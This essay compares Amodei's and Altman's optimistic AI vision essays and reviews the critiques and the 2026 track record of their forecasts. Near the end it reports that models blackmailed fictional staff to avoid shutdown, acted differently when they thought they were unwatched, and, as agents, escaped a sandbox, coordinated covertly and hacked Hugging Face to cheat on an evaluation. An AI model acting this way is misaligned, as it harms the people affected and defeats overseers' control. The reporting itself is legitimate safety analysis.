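# Optimistic essays by AI company leaders and their effect on AI safety work

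## What the two essays say and why Amodei thought hope was needed

A vision essay is a public text in which the head of an AI company describes a good future that artificial intelligence (AI) could bring. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Machines of Loving Grace*. In June 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published *The Gentle Singularity* on his personal blog. Altman's essay is short and had nearly 600,000 readers, according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026). Amodei's is about 14,000 words long and is strongest on biology, a field in which he has done research. According to EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*, Amodei earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton, did postdoctoral research at Stanford's medical school and became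 OpenAI's vice president of research, then left in 2021 to found Anthropic with his sister Daniela.

Both men write about AI far more capable than the systems of their day. Altman uses the common term superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Amodei uses his own term, powerful AI, and defines it more fully. The transition is the period between today's AI and a stable world with powerful AI, when most of the dangers people fear would occur. Safety work is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI. It includes alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. Amodei argues that people working on the dangers need a picture of the good future. Critics call the essays advertising or object that they pass over the transition.

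### Powerful AI and its bottlenecks

Amodei finds the usual term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), imprecise and loaded with hype. Amodei instead gives powerful AI six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch.
- It has every channel open to a person who works remotely: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, the internet. It can order materials or direct an experiment through them, with more skill than the most capable people.
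- It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can run existing robots and laboratory equipment by computer, and in theory could design its own.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world or other software may hold them back.
- The copies can work separately or together, as human colleagues do, perhaps with some groups trained further for particular jobs.

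Amodei summarizes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later, and he set timing aside to ask what would happen in the 5 to 10 years after it arrived. He repeated the full definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a January essay on the risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), he put powerful AI a year or two away if the steady gains from more computing power continued.

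How fast such a system would change the world depends on what Amodei calls the marginal returns to intelligence. In economics, the marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it while the other inputs stay fixed. For example, an air force with too few planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Amodei applies this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

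Amodei lists five things that can keep extra intelligence from helping. Cells, animals and hardware work at their own speed, and experiments often have to run one after another. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few accelerator results to choose between their many theories. Some systems are chaotic, so even vastly more computing power lets us predict them only slightly further ahead. People and institutions impose constraints, such as clinical trial laws and the public's reluctance to change its habits. Finally, physical laws set limits that no amount of intelligence can change.

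Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with six spent on thinking and planning and four on waiting for cells, animals and patients. Thinking a hundred times faster cuts the six years to about three weeks but doesn't shorten the waiting, so the whole project goes only about two and a half times faster. Amodei expects the bottlenecks to ease over time because intelligence can also help remove them, for instance by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals.

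This puts him between people who expect AI to transform the world within seconds or days, as each system builds a smarter one, and people who expect institutions and missing data to prevent most of the gain. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (November 2024), he said he had more sympathy for the second group, and he attributed to it the economist Tyler Cowen's view that radical change would take 50 or 100 years. Amodei's own guess of 5 to 10 years rests partly on watching large companies and governments adopt AI. A few insiders push for it, competition helps their case, and resistance gives way after a long delay. He called this an instinct and said he could easily see how it might be wrong.

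### The compressed 21st century

The central estimate in *Machines of Loving Grace* is that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, which Amodei calls the compressed 21st century. He thinks a small number of discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most are new tools for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He counts about one such discovery a year, and thinks powerful AI could raise the rate tenfold or more by supplying many more talented researchers.

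The whole estimate depends on the factor of ten, which Amodei supports with observations about past discoveries. The same few people often make several discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Successful projects were often small and poorly funded. Most discoveries do not depend on one another, so many teams can work at once.

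These are good reasons to think that talent is scarce in biology, but they don't establish the figure of ten, which Amodei offers as a guess. Repeat discoverers may also have had better laboratories and students, which would produce the same pattern even if returns to intelligence were not high.

Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but "very skeptical" of 100 years in one, although both would mean progress at a hundred times the normal rate or more. He doubts the shorter period because each experiment takes a minimum time, and scientists must repeat the cycle of trying and learning a minimum number of times, since some facts cannot be worked out by reasoning alone. Multiplying the two gives a minimum total time that extra copies of the AI cannot shorten, though they can run more projects in parallel.

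Amodei thinks the estimate allows for clinical trials, because much of their slowness comes from drugs that barely work and need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. If trials delay each drug by about a year and many drugs are tested at once, the work can still fit within a decade.

Amodei then applies the same reasoning to four more areas, and his confidence falls as he goes.

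| Area | Main forecasts for the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | How sure Amodei is |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and health | Prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease; cancer cases and deaths down 95% or more; a human lifespan of about 150 years | His "basic prediction", though he expects errors in the details |
| Neuroscience and mind | Cures or very effective treatments for most mental illness | The same reasoning and the same speed as in biology |
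| Economic development and poverty | Perhaps half of the health benefits reach even the poorest countries; 20% yearly growth in the developing world as a "dream scenario" | Optimistic about health, "hopeful, though not confident" about growth |
| Peace and governance | Democracies lead the world; fairer courts and better public services | Sees no strong reason why AI should favor democracy or peace |
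| Work and meaning | People find meaning without paid work; the economy needs some new arrangement | Admits "a lack of clear answers" |

The order follows from the list of bottlenecks. Intelligence can solve laboratory problems, but poverty also involves corruption and weak institutions, and in politics AI can help both sides of a conflict. Amodei says he is less able to predict what will happen to work, though not necessarily more pessimistic about it. As long as AI does 90% of a job, he expects the remaining 10% to keep people employed and raise their pay. In the long run he thinks AI will become so good and so cheap that this will no longer hold, and he suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the solution.

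The chapter on peace also contains the essay's most detailed plan. Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing the supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying rivals' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that support it, until its adversaries found it better to accept the bargain than to compete. He calls this an "entente strategy", after the title of a then forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research institute. The plan addresses who should lead during the transition to powerful AI, but not the separate problem of how to make the coalition's AI safe.

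### Altman's gentle takeoff

Altman writes in more general terms. He opens by saying that "the takeoff has started". Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, explains that takeoff is the field's word for the moment when AI begins to improve itself, and that people disagree about whether it would be slow or fast. The singularity in Altman's title is an older idea, which Fortune (2026) credits the futurist Ray Kurzweil with helping to popularize in a 2005 book. The book predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of people and computers around 2045. Altman's description of the singularity as gentle suggests to Kahn that he sides with those who expect a slower takeoff.

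Altman makes three dated forecasts, each more tentative than the one before. He writes that 2025 has already brought agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that can do real cognitive work. He says 2026 "will likely" bring systems that can arrive at novel insights, and 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. He expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, and people to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes.

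Altman's forecast relies on several self-reinforcing loops. In the most important, AI speeds up research, and some of that research produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Scientists already report being two or three times more productive with AI, and progress would look quite different if a decade's worth of research could be done in a year or a month. Altman calls the present stage "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". In the full version, AI would do the research that produces the next, more capable AI. In a second loop, the value that AI creates pays for more data centers. In a third, people build the first million humanoid robots the old way, and those robots then mine, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, chips and data centers. Once building data centers is largely automated, the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of electricity.

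Amodei also expects AI to help build better AI, but he discusses this in a footnote, where he assumes the loop will matter less than people imagine because experiments and institutions will limit what smarter systems can achieve. Altman has no comparable account of bottlenecks. In his essay, the change is gentle because people adapt to almost anything and soon take each wonder for granted. He accepts that whole classes of jobs will go away, and expects the new wealth to make generous policies affordable.

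Near the end, Altman turns to safety and proposes two steps. The first is to solve the alignment problem, by which he means a robust guarantee that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want over the long term. His example of failure is the social media feed, which is very good at keeping people scrolling even when, on reflection, they would want something else. The second is then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without one person, company or country controlling too much of it. Users would have a lot of freedom within broad bounds that society sets, and Altman wants the conversation about those bounds to start soon.

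The order of the steps matters because wide access to a misaligned superintelligence would spread the harm. But Altman gives no method or date for step one, while the loops he describes are already running. Neither he nor Amodei proposes pacing in his essay, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Both men have since moved in that direction. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Altman has asked for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, and Amodei for a "speed limit" on AI development.

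### From a hopeful picture to safety work

Amodei, unlike Altman, explains why he thought a hopeful essay was worth writing. He begins with four reasons he usually talks about risks instead. First, he sees more leverage there, because market forces will produce many of AI's benefits whatever any one person does, while action can greatly change the risks. Second, AI companies that praise AI sound like propagandists, and he thinks too much of this is bad for the soul. Third, he dislikes the grandiosity of leaders who talk as if they were prophets bringing salvation. Fourth, visions of the far future tend to have a science-fiction tone that puts most people off and makes the claims seem unreal.

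Amodei's point about leverage makes his essay harder to justify. If the benefits of AI will mostly arrive anyway, describing them does little to bring them about, and time is better spent on the risks. A vision essay is then justified only if it improves the work on risks. Amodei argues only briefly that it can. He says people need something to fight for, a shared goal that lets them "rise above their squabbles". Fear motivates too, he writes, "but it's not enough: we need hope as well."

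On the podcast, he called the argument from leverage logical but flawed: "If you only talk about risks, your brain only thinks about risks." He wanted people to see that someone can be excited about AI and serious about its dangers for the same reason, since the dangers could derail the benefits. He also thought that investors and AI companies talked about benefits all the time but rarely got specific, so a detailed account from someone known for worrying about risk might have more influence. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that both AI accelerationists, who want development to go faster, and safety advocates had failed to give people something inspiring to fight for.

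The argument depends mainly on the psychological claims that fear alone produces too little effort and that a concrete picture of success produces more. Both are plausible and testable, but Amodei offers no evidence for either in the essay.

Even if both are true, a vision can help safety work in two ways. It can motivate more people to join the work or stay in it longer, and it can direct them to specific problems. A programmer who reads that AI could prevent Alzheimer's disease may decide to spend a career on making AI safe, but will still not know how to find out whether a model is deceiving its developers.

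*Machines of Loving Grace* offers a good deal of motivation. Amodei hopes that today's children will one day hear of disease the way adults now hear of scurvy, and predicts that many people will be "literally moved to tears" if the vision comes true. The essay also directs effort, though mostly outside AI safety, towards better laboratory tools, faster clinical trials, getting medicines to poor countries and strengthening democracies. Amodei mentions alignment in passing, in the list of bottlenecks, where he notes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and adds in brackets that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". The essay presents interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models and a major branch of safety research, as a help to neuroscience and a way to check AI used in courts for hidden bias.

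*The Gentle Singularity* gives more direction on alignment than Amodei does, but less motivation for safety work. Altman makes solving alignment the first step and says roughly what that would mean. But he also describes a future that will feel "impressive but manageable" and closes with the wish that humanity pass through superintelligence "uneventfully". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, read the piece as an attempt to convince people that everything will be fine. A reader who is convinced has less reason to take up safety work, however attractive the future looks.

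Neither essay contains a research plan for alignment, which would name the failures to look for in a model, the tests that could reveal them, and the results that would justify building the next model. Altman's first step only states a goal. Amodei sets out to describe a world in which "everything goes right", and so takes success as given. He turned to the dangers fifteen months later in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called a sequel. There he sorts them into five groups, beginning with AI systems that act on hostile goals of their own, and describes the essay as an attempt to begin making a "battle plan".

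## Objections to the essays: advertising, and silence about the transition

### The charge of advertising

Altman and Amodei run companies that sell AI and need investors to pay for the next model. Amodei worried about sounding like a propagandist, and several critics think he sounded like one.

The timing supports their case. On September 23, 2024, less than three weeks before *Machines of Loving Grace* appeared, *Anthropic Has Floated $40 Billion Valuation in Funding Talks* (Gardizy and Clark, 2024) reported that the company had started talking to investors. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly in early talks to raise new funding* (2024), the talks were at an early stage, the original report relied on an unnamed investor, and Anthropic planned to present at a Morgan Stanley conference in October. Quartz pointed out the coincidence when the essay came out. eDiscovery Today (2024),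 drawing on Kylie Robison's article in The Verge, saw a pattern. Altman's earlier essay *The Intelligence Age* had promised "massive prosperity" shortly before OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, and now Anthropic hoped to raise up to $7 billion.

The dates show that Amodei had a financial interest in being believed. They are weaker evidence of why he wrote, because the leading AI companies raise money so often that almost any essay by one of their leaders would come out near a funding round.

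Altman's essay was also conveniently timed, though for a different reason. James Pethokoukis (2025), in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, read it as a serious piece meant to inform and persuade. Amodei had recently warned of 20% unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. Pethokoukis thinks Altman was responding to public anxiety about AI by presenting superintelligence as inevitable but gradual, so that resistance would fade. This is not a hostile reading, since Pethokoukis writes a pro-growth newsletter and is sympathetic to the gentle forecast.

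Émile Torres, a critic of transhumanism (the project of using technology to move beyond human biology), makes a harsher accusation. *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap* (Torres, 2026) calls Amodei's talk of curing diseases part of a marketing strategy. Torres argues that the promise of cures wins over ordinary people, while the real goal is to replace the human condition with a posthuman one. Torres's evidence is a passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* on "biological freedom", in which people gain full control over their weight, appearance and reproduction. Torres may be right about what Amodei wants, but Amodei published the passage in the same essay as the cures, so he doesn't seem to be hiding it.

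Critics also call frightening texts advertising, which is a larger problem for the charge. Fortune (2026) called *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's essay on the risks, a "novella-length marketing message" as well as a sincere call to action. It saw marketing in the essay because Amodei keeps citing Claude's constitution, the document of values Anthropic uses in training, as a protection against those risks, and the constitution also sets Claude apart from competing products. Belshaw dismissed Amodei's warnings about jobs by quoting the journalist Allison Morrow, who compared him to the head of a soda company announcing that soda-making technology had become good enough to ruin the economy. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats the whole idea of human-level AI, including Amodei's country of geniuses, as marketing imagery.

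Any statement that AI will be very powerful advertises AI, whether the speaker promises cures or warns of disaster. Readers therefore can't use the advertising objection to judge whether a hopeful essay is less honest than a fearful one. The objection does justify giving a number no extra weight just because it comes from a chief executive. The tenfold rate of discovery in *Machines of Loving Grace*, for example, has to be judged only on Amodei's observations about biology.

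### Judging authors by the costs they accept

A better test of sincerity is whether the author makes the sacrifices the essay implies. An insincere person can write such an essay as easily as a sincere one, but a sincere person will find it easier to give up money or a lead over competitors.

Suppose a reader thinks a chief executive is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. Both kinds would publish a hopeful essay, so the reader can't judge sincerity from the essay. Now suppose the company cancels a profitable product for safety reasons, which a sincere executive would do half the time and an insincere one a tenth of the time. The odds that the executive is sincere rise from even to five to one. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds for any sacrifice that sincere people are more willing to make.

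The two essays imply different sacrifices for safety. Amodei wrote that the risks are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. If so, Anthropic should be willing to lose revenue or time to reduce them. Altman put solving alignment before making superintelligence widely available, which implies that OpenAI should hold back a system it cannot align, even if it would sell well.

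Amodei has given his own examples of what safety costs Anthropic. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he said that the company had worked on interpretability for about four years with no commercial return. In his essay on the risks, he wrote that it runs classifiers, programs that detect and block answers useful for making biological weapons, and that on some models these account for nearly 5% of the running cost. These expenses are real, but they also earn the company a reputation for safety, which helps it sell to cautious businesses and so offsets part of the cost. Amodei also says people warned him that criticizing government policy would bring unfavorable treatment, but Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it did so.

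Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) applies a much stricter version of the test. Karpf has studied technology executives' manifestos for years and believes that Amodei means what he writes. But he argues that Amodei's proposals for regulation all benefit Anthropic, for instance by requiring competitors to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. His main evidence is Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public during what Amodei describes as a dangerous race, which Karpf takes to show that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public."

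But failing the test doesn't always mean insincerity. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger said that the chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products but are frightened of what they are building. He thinks they would like someone to stop the race and wrongly believe that nobody can. A leader with that belief would see little point in slowing down alone, since a competitor would take the company's place. The test also measures only sincerity, and someone can make great sacrifices for a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

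### What the essays assume

Even a reader who trusts both men can object that they skip the hard part. Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI #86*, called *Machines of Loving Grace* a mostly good account of what people could do with powerful AI if they had years of relative normality and had already solved alignment and control. He doubted that the normality would last, because even if people stayed in control, competition between companies and countries would probably push them to deploy AI faster than society could adapt.

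One reader replied under the post that Amodei had covered this, because an aligned AI would refuse to go too fast even under market pressure. The answer was that this reading was possible but probably not what Amodei meant, and that if it was, he should be much more explicit. The defense also makes the omission more serious, because if alignment keeps the decade calm, the whole forecast depends on a step that Amodei does not explain.

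Mowshowitz made the same complaint about *The Gentle Singularity* and added that Altman's two steps conflict. An AI that follows each user's wishes will not always act on what people collectively want, and Altman leaves society to resolve the conflict. Altman also relies on society's resilience, which is hard to assume once the most capable minds are no longer human. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Eli Lifland, who objected that Altman's example of the social media feed makes alignment look like a matter of choosing long-term goals over short-term ones. Lifland worries mainly that developers will be unable to give a superintelligence any goal reliably. Mowshowitz wrote that describing how good the future could be is "not the hard part," though he accepted that some people need to hear it.

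On LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write, readers of Amodei's essay found another unstated assumption. One asked why AI would remain only somewhat smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years, when Amodei gives no reason for progress to stop there. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity, suggested several possible reasons:

- Alignment methods that work on genius-level AI might fail on much smarter systems, so developers would have to wait for better ones.
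- A leading country or company might use its advantage to stop rival projects and then choose to go slowly.
- Slow experiments and regulations might hold back an AI that respects the law.

The employee saw nothing dishonest in the essay and believed it reflected Amodei's real views. But they also put the chance of far stranger outcomes within a decade, such as copying human minds into computers, at 50 to 60%, and agreed that Amodei should have been clearer that his forecast might include a deliberate slowdown. This concession is significant because it means the moderate future Amodei describes may depend on that slowdown.

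A second commenter reported that the word "extinction" appeared nowhere on Anthropic's website or Amodei's. Anthropic wrote about "catastrophic" risk instead, which could mean as little as $100 million in damage. *Machines of Loving Grace* was written for a much broader audience than anything Anthropic had published on extinction. The commenter concluded that the company was filtering what it shared and giving the public too positive a picture of AI. The same discussion included counterevidence: Amodei had called existential risk a serious possibility in written testimony to the US Senate in 2023, and he had signed a public statement on extinction risk.

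Another reader defended the essay by pointing to its second paragraph, where Amodei says he is describing a world in which everything goes right. The critic answered that this explained one essay but not the pattern across all of Anthropic's writing. A third participant was glad of the essay, saying that everyone benefits from positive stories about AI but too few people write them.

The second paragraph shows that Amodei doesn't hide his main assumption, but the omission still matters because the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives are a large part of the transition. He also applies the assumption unevenly, giving a plan to prevent a victory by authoritarian governments but none to prevent misaligned AI.

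### Tegmark's reply to the coalition plan

On October 13, 2024, within days of the essay's publication, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark responded to Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies to lead in powerful AI. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he argued that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests, whatever one's ethics or geopolitical preferences.

Amodei's plan works only if the winner can control the AI it builds; otherwise, the first country to reach powerful AI loses along with everyone else. If the United States races China to build it, Tegmark wrote, "the only winners will be machines." The next month, according to Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024), he called the contest a "Hopium War", driven by false hope that people can control the result. He proposes tool AI instead, systems that do particular tasks under human control, with regulation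 like that for human cloning and biological weapons.

Amodei in effect replied in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, but that denying those countries chips for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. This gives the coalition's lead a safety purpose that it lacked in the 2024 version.

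The disagreement is then about whether a few more years of care would be enough to make powerful AI controllable. The lead is valuable if they would, but it only postpones the disaster if nobody learns to control such systems in that time. Krueger also rejects the premise that others would continue, because the same bottleneck could stop everyone. He told the committee that the race could not go on at anything like its present pace if no company or country could get huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them.

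### What Amodei's second essay answers

*The Adolescence of Technology* is the fullest reply to the complaint about the transition. Amodei describes the first essay as the dream of a civilization that had already reached adulthood and dealt with the risks. The second is about getting there. He imagines 50 million geniuses appearing in one country around 2027 and asks what a national security adviser should fear:

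- **Autonomy risks.** The AI may act on goals of its own. In one experiment, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown button, and other companies' models often did the same. Amodei proposes training on a constitution, interpretability, monitoring with public disclosure of problems, and laws that require AI companies to be transparent.
- **Misuse for destruction.** AI could give a disturbed loner the skills of an expert virologist. Amodei wants classifiers, compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genes, and better defenses such as quickly adaptable vaccines.
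- **Misuse for seizing power.** A government or company could use autonomous weapons, surveillance and propaganda to rule without needing many people's cooperation. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but his list includes democracies and AI companies.
- **Economic disruption.** AI could disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years and concentrate wealth enough to break society. His remedies include progressive taxation and large-scale giving by the rich.
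- **Indirect effects.** Very fast progress could bring unstable enhancements to human biology, addiction to AI or a loss of purpose. He hopes that trustworthy AI will help to foresee such problems.

This answers much of the objection. The section on autonomy points safety researchers to particular failures and methods, which neither vision essay did. It also explains why passing a test may not be enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested, and a model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal beliefs to make it think it was not being tested. Amodei also writes openly about AI exterminating humanity, so the LessWrong complaint about vocabulary no longer applies to him.

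Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought Amodei's essay was useful for newcomers but still too soft. He objected to the mild label "autonomy risks" for what others call AI takeover, and to the assumption that AI would stay near the level of the geniuses Amodei describes instead of quickly improving itself. He also thought Amodei misrepresented the pessimists by saying their argument assumes an AI obsessed with a single goal. Mowshowitz replied that power is useful for almost any goal or mixture of goals, so the argument doesn't require a single goal.

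His most practical criticism is that Amodei asks for too little. Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but moved away from that position in September 2026, when he proposed pacing. He lists defenses against misaligned AI but names no test result that would make a developer stop before building the next model. For biological weapons he describes something closer to a rule, since Anthropic added its classifiers when tests showed its models nearing a danger threshold.

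The second essay also came 15 months after the first. In between, readers could find a long account by Amodei of the good future but no comparable account of the dangers, although he wrote about interpretability and spoke about risk elsewhere. He says that AI opportunity was driving many political decisions in 2025 and 2026, and that concern about risk had become unpopular. He blames this partly on sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024, while Mowshowitz blames a coordinated campaign by economic interests. Amodei does not ask whether hopeful essays by company leaders contributed, and neither he nor his critics offer evidence that would settle this.

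### Wise optimism and an unwanted future

The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, takes a position between the two camps. He thinks superintelligence could well help people discover "recipes for ruin", his term for simple, inexpensive ways for a small group to do catastrophic damage. He also thinks optimists make the future, because they have the vision and drive to act. He considers optimists wise if they study the danger closely and then work to overcome it, and foolish if they deny it, like a cancer patient who decides to think positively and carry on as before.

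Nielsen welcomes the visions of Altman and Amodei because understanding the threat also requires a strong sense of what is possible, though he notes that both men have a stake in the matter. But he also argues that an imagined technology, described concretely enough, becomes a goal around which thousands of people organize their careers and money. Human-level AI is his main example, and he calls shared belief its most valuable accelerant. A vivid picture of what powerful AI could do may therefore attract people to building it as much as to making it safe.

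Companies will supply some of that safety on their own. After three Comet airliners crashed in their first year of service, sales never recovered and other manufacturers learned to build safer jets. Markets do much worse when harm is slow, spread out or hard to see. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer had replaced a refrigerant that killed people when it leaked. The damage took decades to discover, and it took an international treaty to end the chemicals' use. Nielsen wants institutions that can protect against this second kind of harm from AI, and he calls speeding up safety and capability together "coceleration". He adds that solving alignment would not be enough, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous harm in the hands of a dictator or a cult.

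Torres raises a different problem, that some readers do not want the future the essays describe. In *Techno-optimism as digital eugenics*, Benjamin Riley (2024) had a similar reaction to *Machines of Loving Grace*. He mocked the hope that people might live as long as they want, and objected to treating human institutions mainly as obstacles to intelligence. He was especially hostile to one possible arrangement Amodei raises for a world without paid work, in which AI systems run the economy and hand out resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people.

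Amodei can reply that biological freedom means letting people choose, and that he admits he has no clear answers about work. Neither reply helps much with the essay's purpose of giving people a shared goal. Readers like Torres and Riley see his picture of success as a reason to oppose building powerful AI at all.

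## The record since publication: forecasts, later statements and company decisions

By December 2026 *Machines of Loving Grace* was two years old and *The Gentle Singularity* eighteen months old. Most of Amodei's forecasts are timed from the arrival of powerful AI, so checking them has to start with his six-part definition of that term.

### Whether powerful AI has arrived

AI partly meets the first property, being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Amodei's examples included proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult software. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Claude found the proof with Alpöge's guidance, and Landymore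 reports that the proof threw the mathematics world into disarray. Amodei wrote in his policy essay that models now write most of the code at the big AI developers, though four years earlier they could hardly write one line that made sense.

Results are weaker on tasks that a computer can't check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new tests of AI systems and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer can check a proof or a program, which makes it easy to train a model by rewarding correct answers, but no such check exists for a good research question. Safety work, including the design of tests, relies heavily on judgment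 that can't be checked this way, so AI may speed up the building of new models more than the work of making them safe.

The second property is access to every channel a remote worker has, and the fourth is the ability to control robots and laboratory equipment by computer. Current agents can use the internet and write and run programs, and they are very good at finding flaws in software. Amodei's standard is greater skill than the most capable people across all such work, including directing experiments. Success in mathematics and programming is poor evidence that agents meet it.

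Amodei's third property is working alone for hours, days or weeks. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on tasks with checkable answers. They found that this figure doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, time horizons would reach a 40-hour working week in about two months and a 160-hour working month in about nine.

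*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the charts in its title greatly overstate what AI does in real work. Naam compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with task lengths estimated from the same models' general capability scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The two kinds of data cover different work, since benchmark tasks are well specified and research jobs inside a company usually aren't. AI can therefore do days of work alone when the goal is clear, but much less when it is vague.

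The last two properties Amodei imagined are that the AI runs as millions of copies and that these can work separately or together. Lambert (2026) writes in *Where I stand on RSI* that a few organizations, mainly OpenAI and Anthropic, now run thousands of agents at once. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That shows large-scale cooperation, but 10,000 agents is only 1% of one million copies.

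AI has not yet met Amodei's full definition of powerful AI, but it met several parts of that definition in 2026, the earliest year he had thought powerful AI could arrive.

Amodei's 2024 expectation that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, would matter less than people imagined has held up less well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Researchers at both organizations were also very unsure how to interpret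 much of the evidence. But Amodei now agrees that this feedback loop matters, and Altman's 2025 description of an early, "larval" form of it was closer to what happened.

### What AI has delivered in medicine

None of Amodei's medical forecasts is due yet, because he gave them 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI. If it arrived at the end of 2027, that period would end between 2032 and 2037. The fact that cancer still exists today can't settle whether he was right, and neither can a promising new drug.

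*Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in September Insilico Medicine treated the first patient in a new trial of rentosertib, a drug it created with generative AI to treat a progressive lung disease. The trial is expected to involve 320 patients over 52 weeks. AI may have shortened the design of the drug, but testing it in patients still takes a year. Amodei's forecast allows for that delay if AI can supply many good candidates at once, and one drug doesn't show whether it can.

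The *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker*, on the independent website AI Progress Tracker, divides Amodei's essay into 18 predictions and scores the world's progress on each. On November 30, 2026, the average score was 18%. Biology and health scored 22%, and the prediction of 20% yearly growth in the developing world scored 5%. Each week, an AI model reads the news and proposes score changes under fixed rules. A score can rise only if AI played a direct part in an improvement, but a worsening official statistic, a policy reversal or a documented failure can lower it whether or not AI was involved. For example, the infectious disease score fell two points in November because the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles elimination status. The tracker is useful as a list of what Amodei predicted. Its scores are judgments, as the site makes clear, and an average of 18% doesn't mean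 that 18% of the work is done.

### Altman's forecasts and the Hugging Face break-in

Altman predicted that 2026 would bring systems that could produce novel insights. That year's results in mathematics easily meet the forecast, although the most famous one came from a competitor's model. His prediction about robots is for 2027, so it cannot be checked yet.

His hope for an uneventful passage through superintelligence has held up less well. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on the test. Early reports described a single agent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated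 through a message board of their own, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

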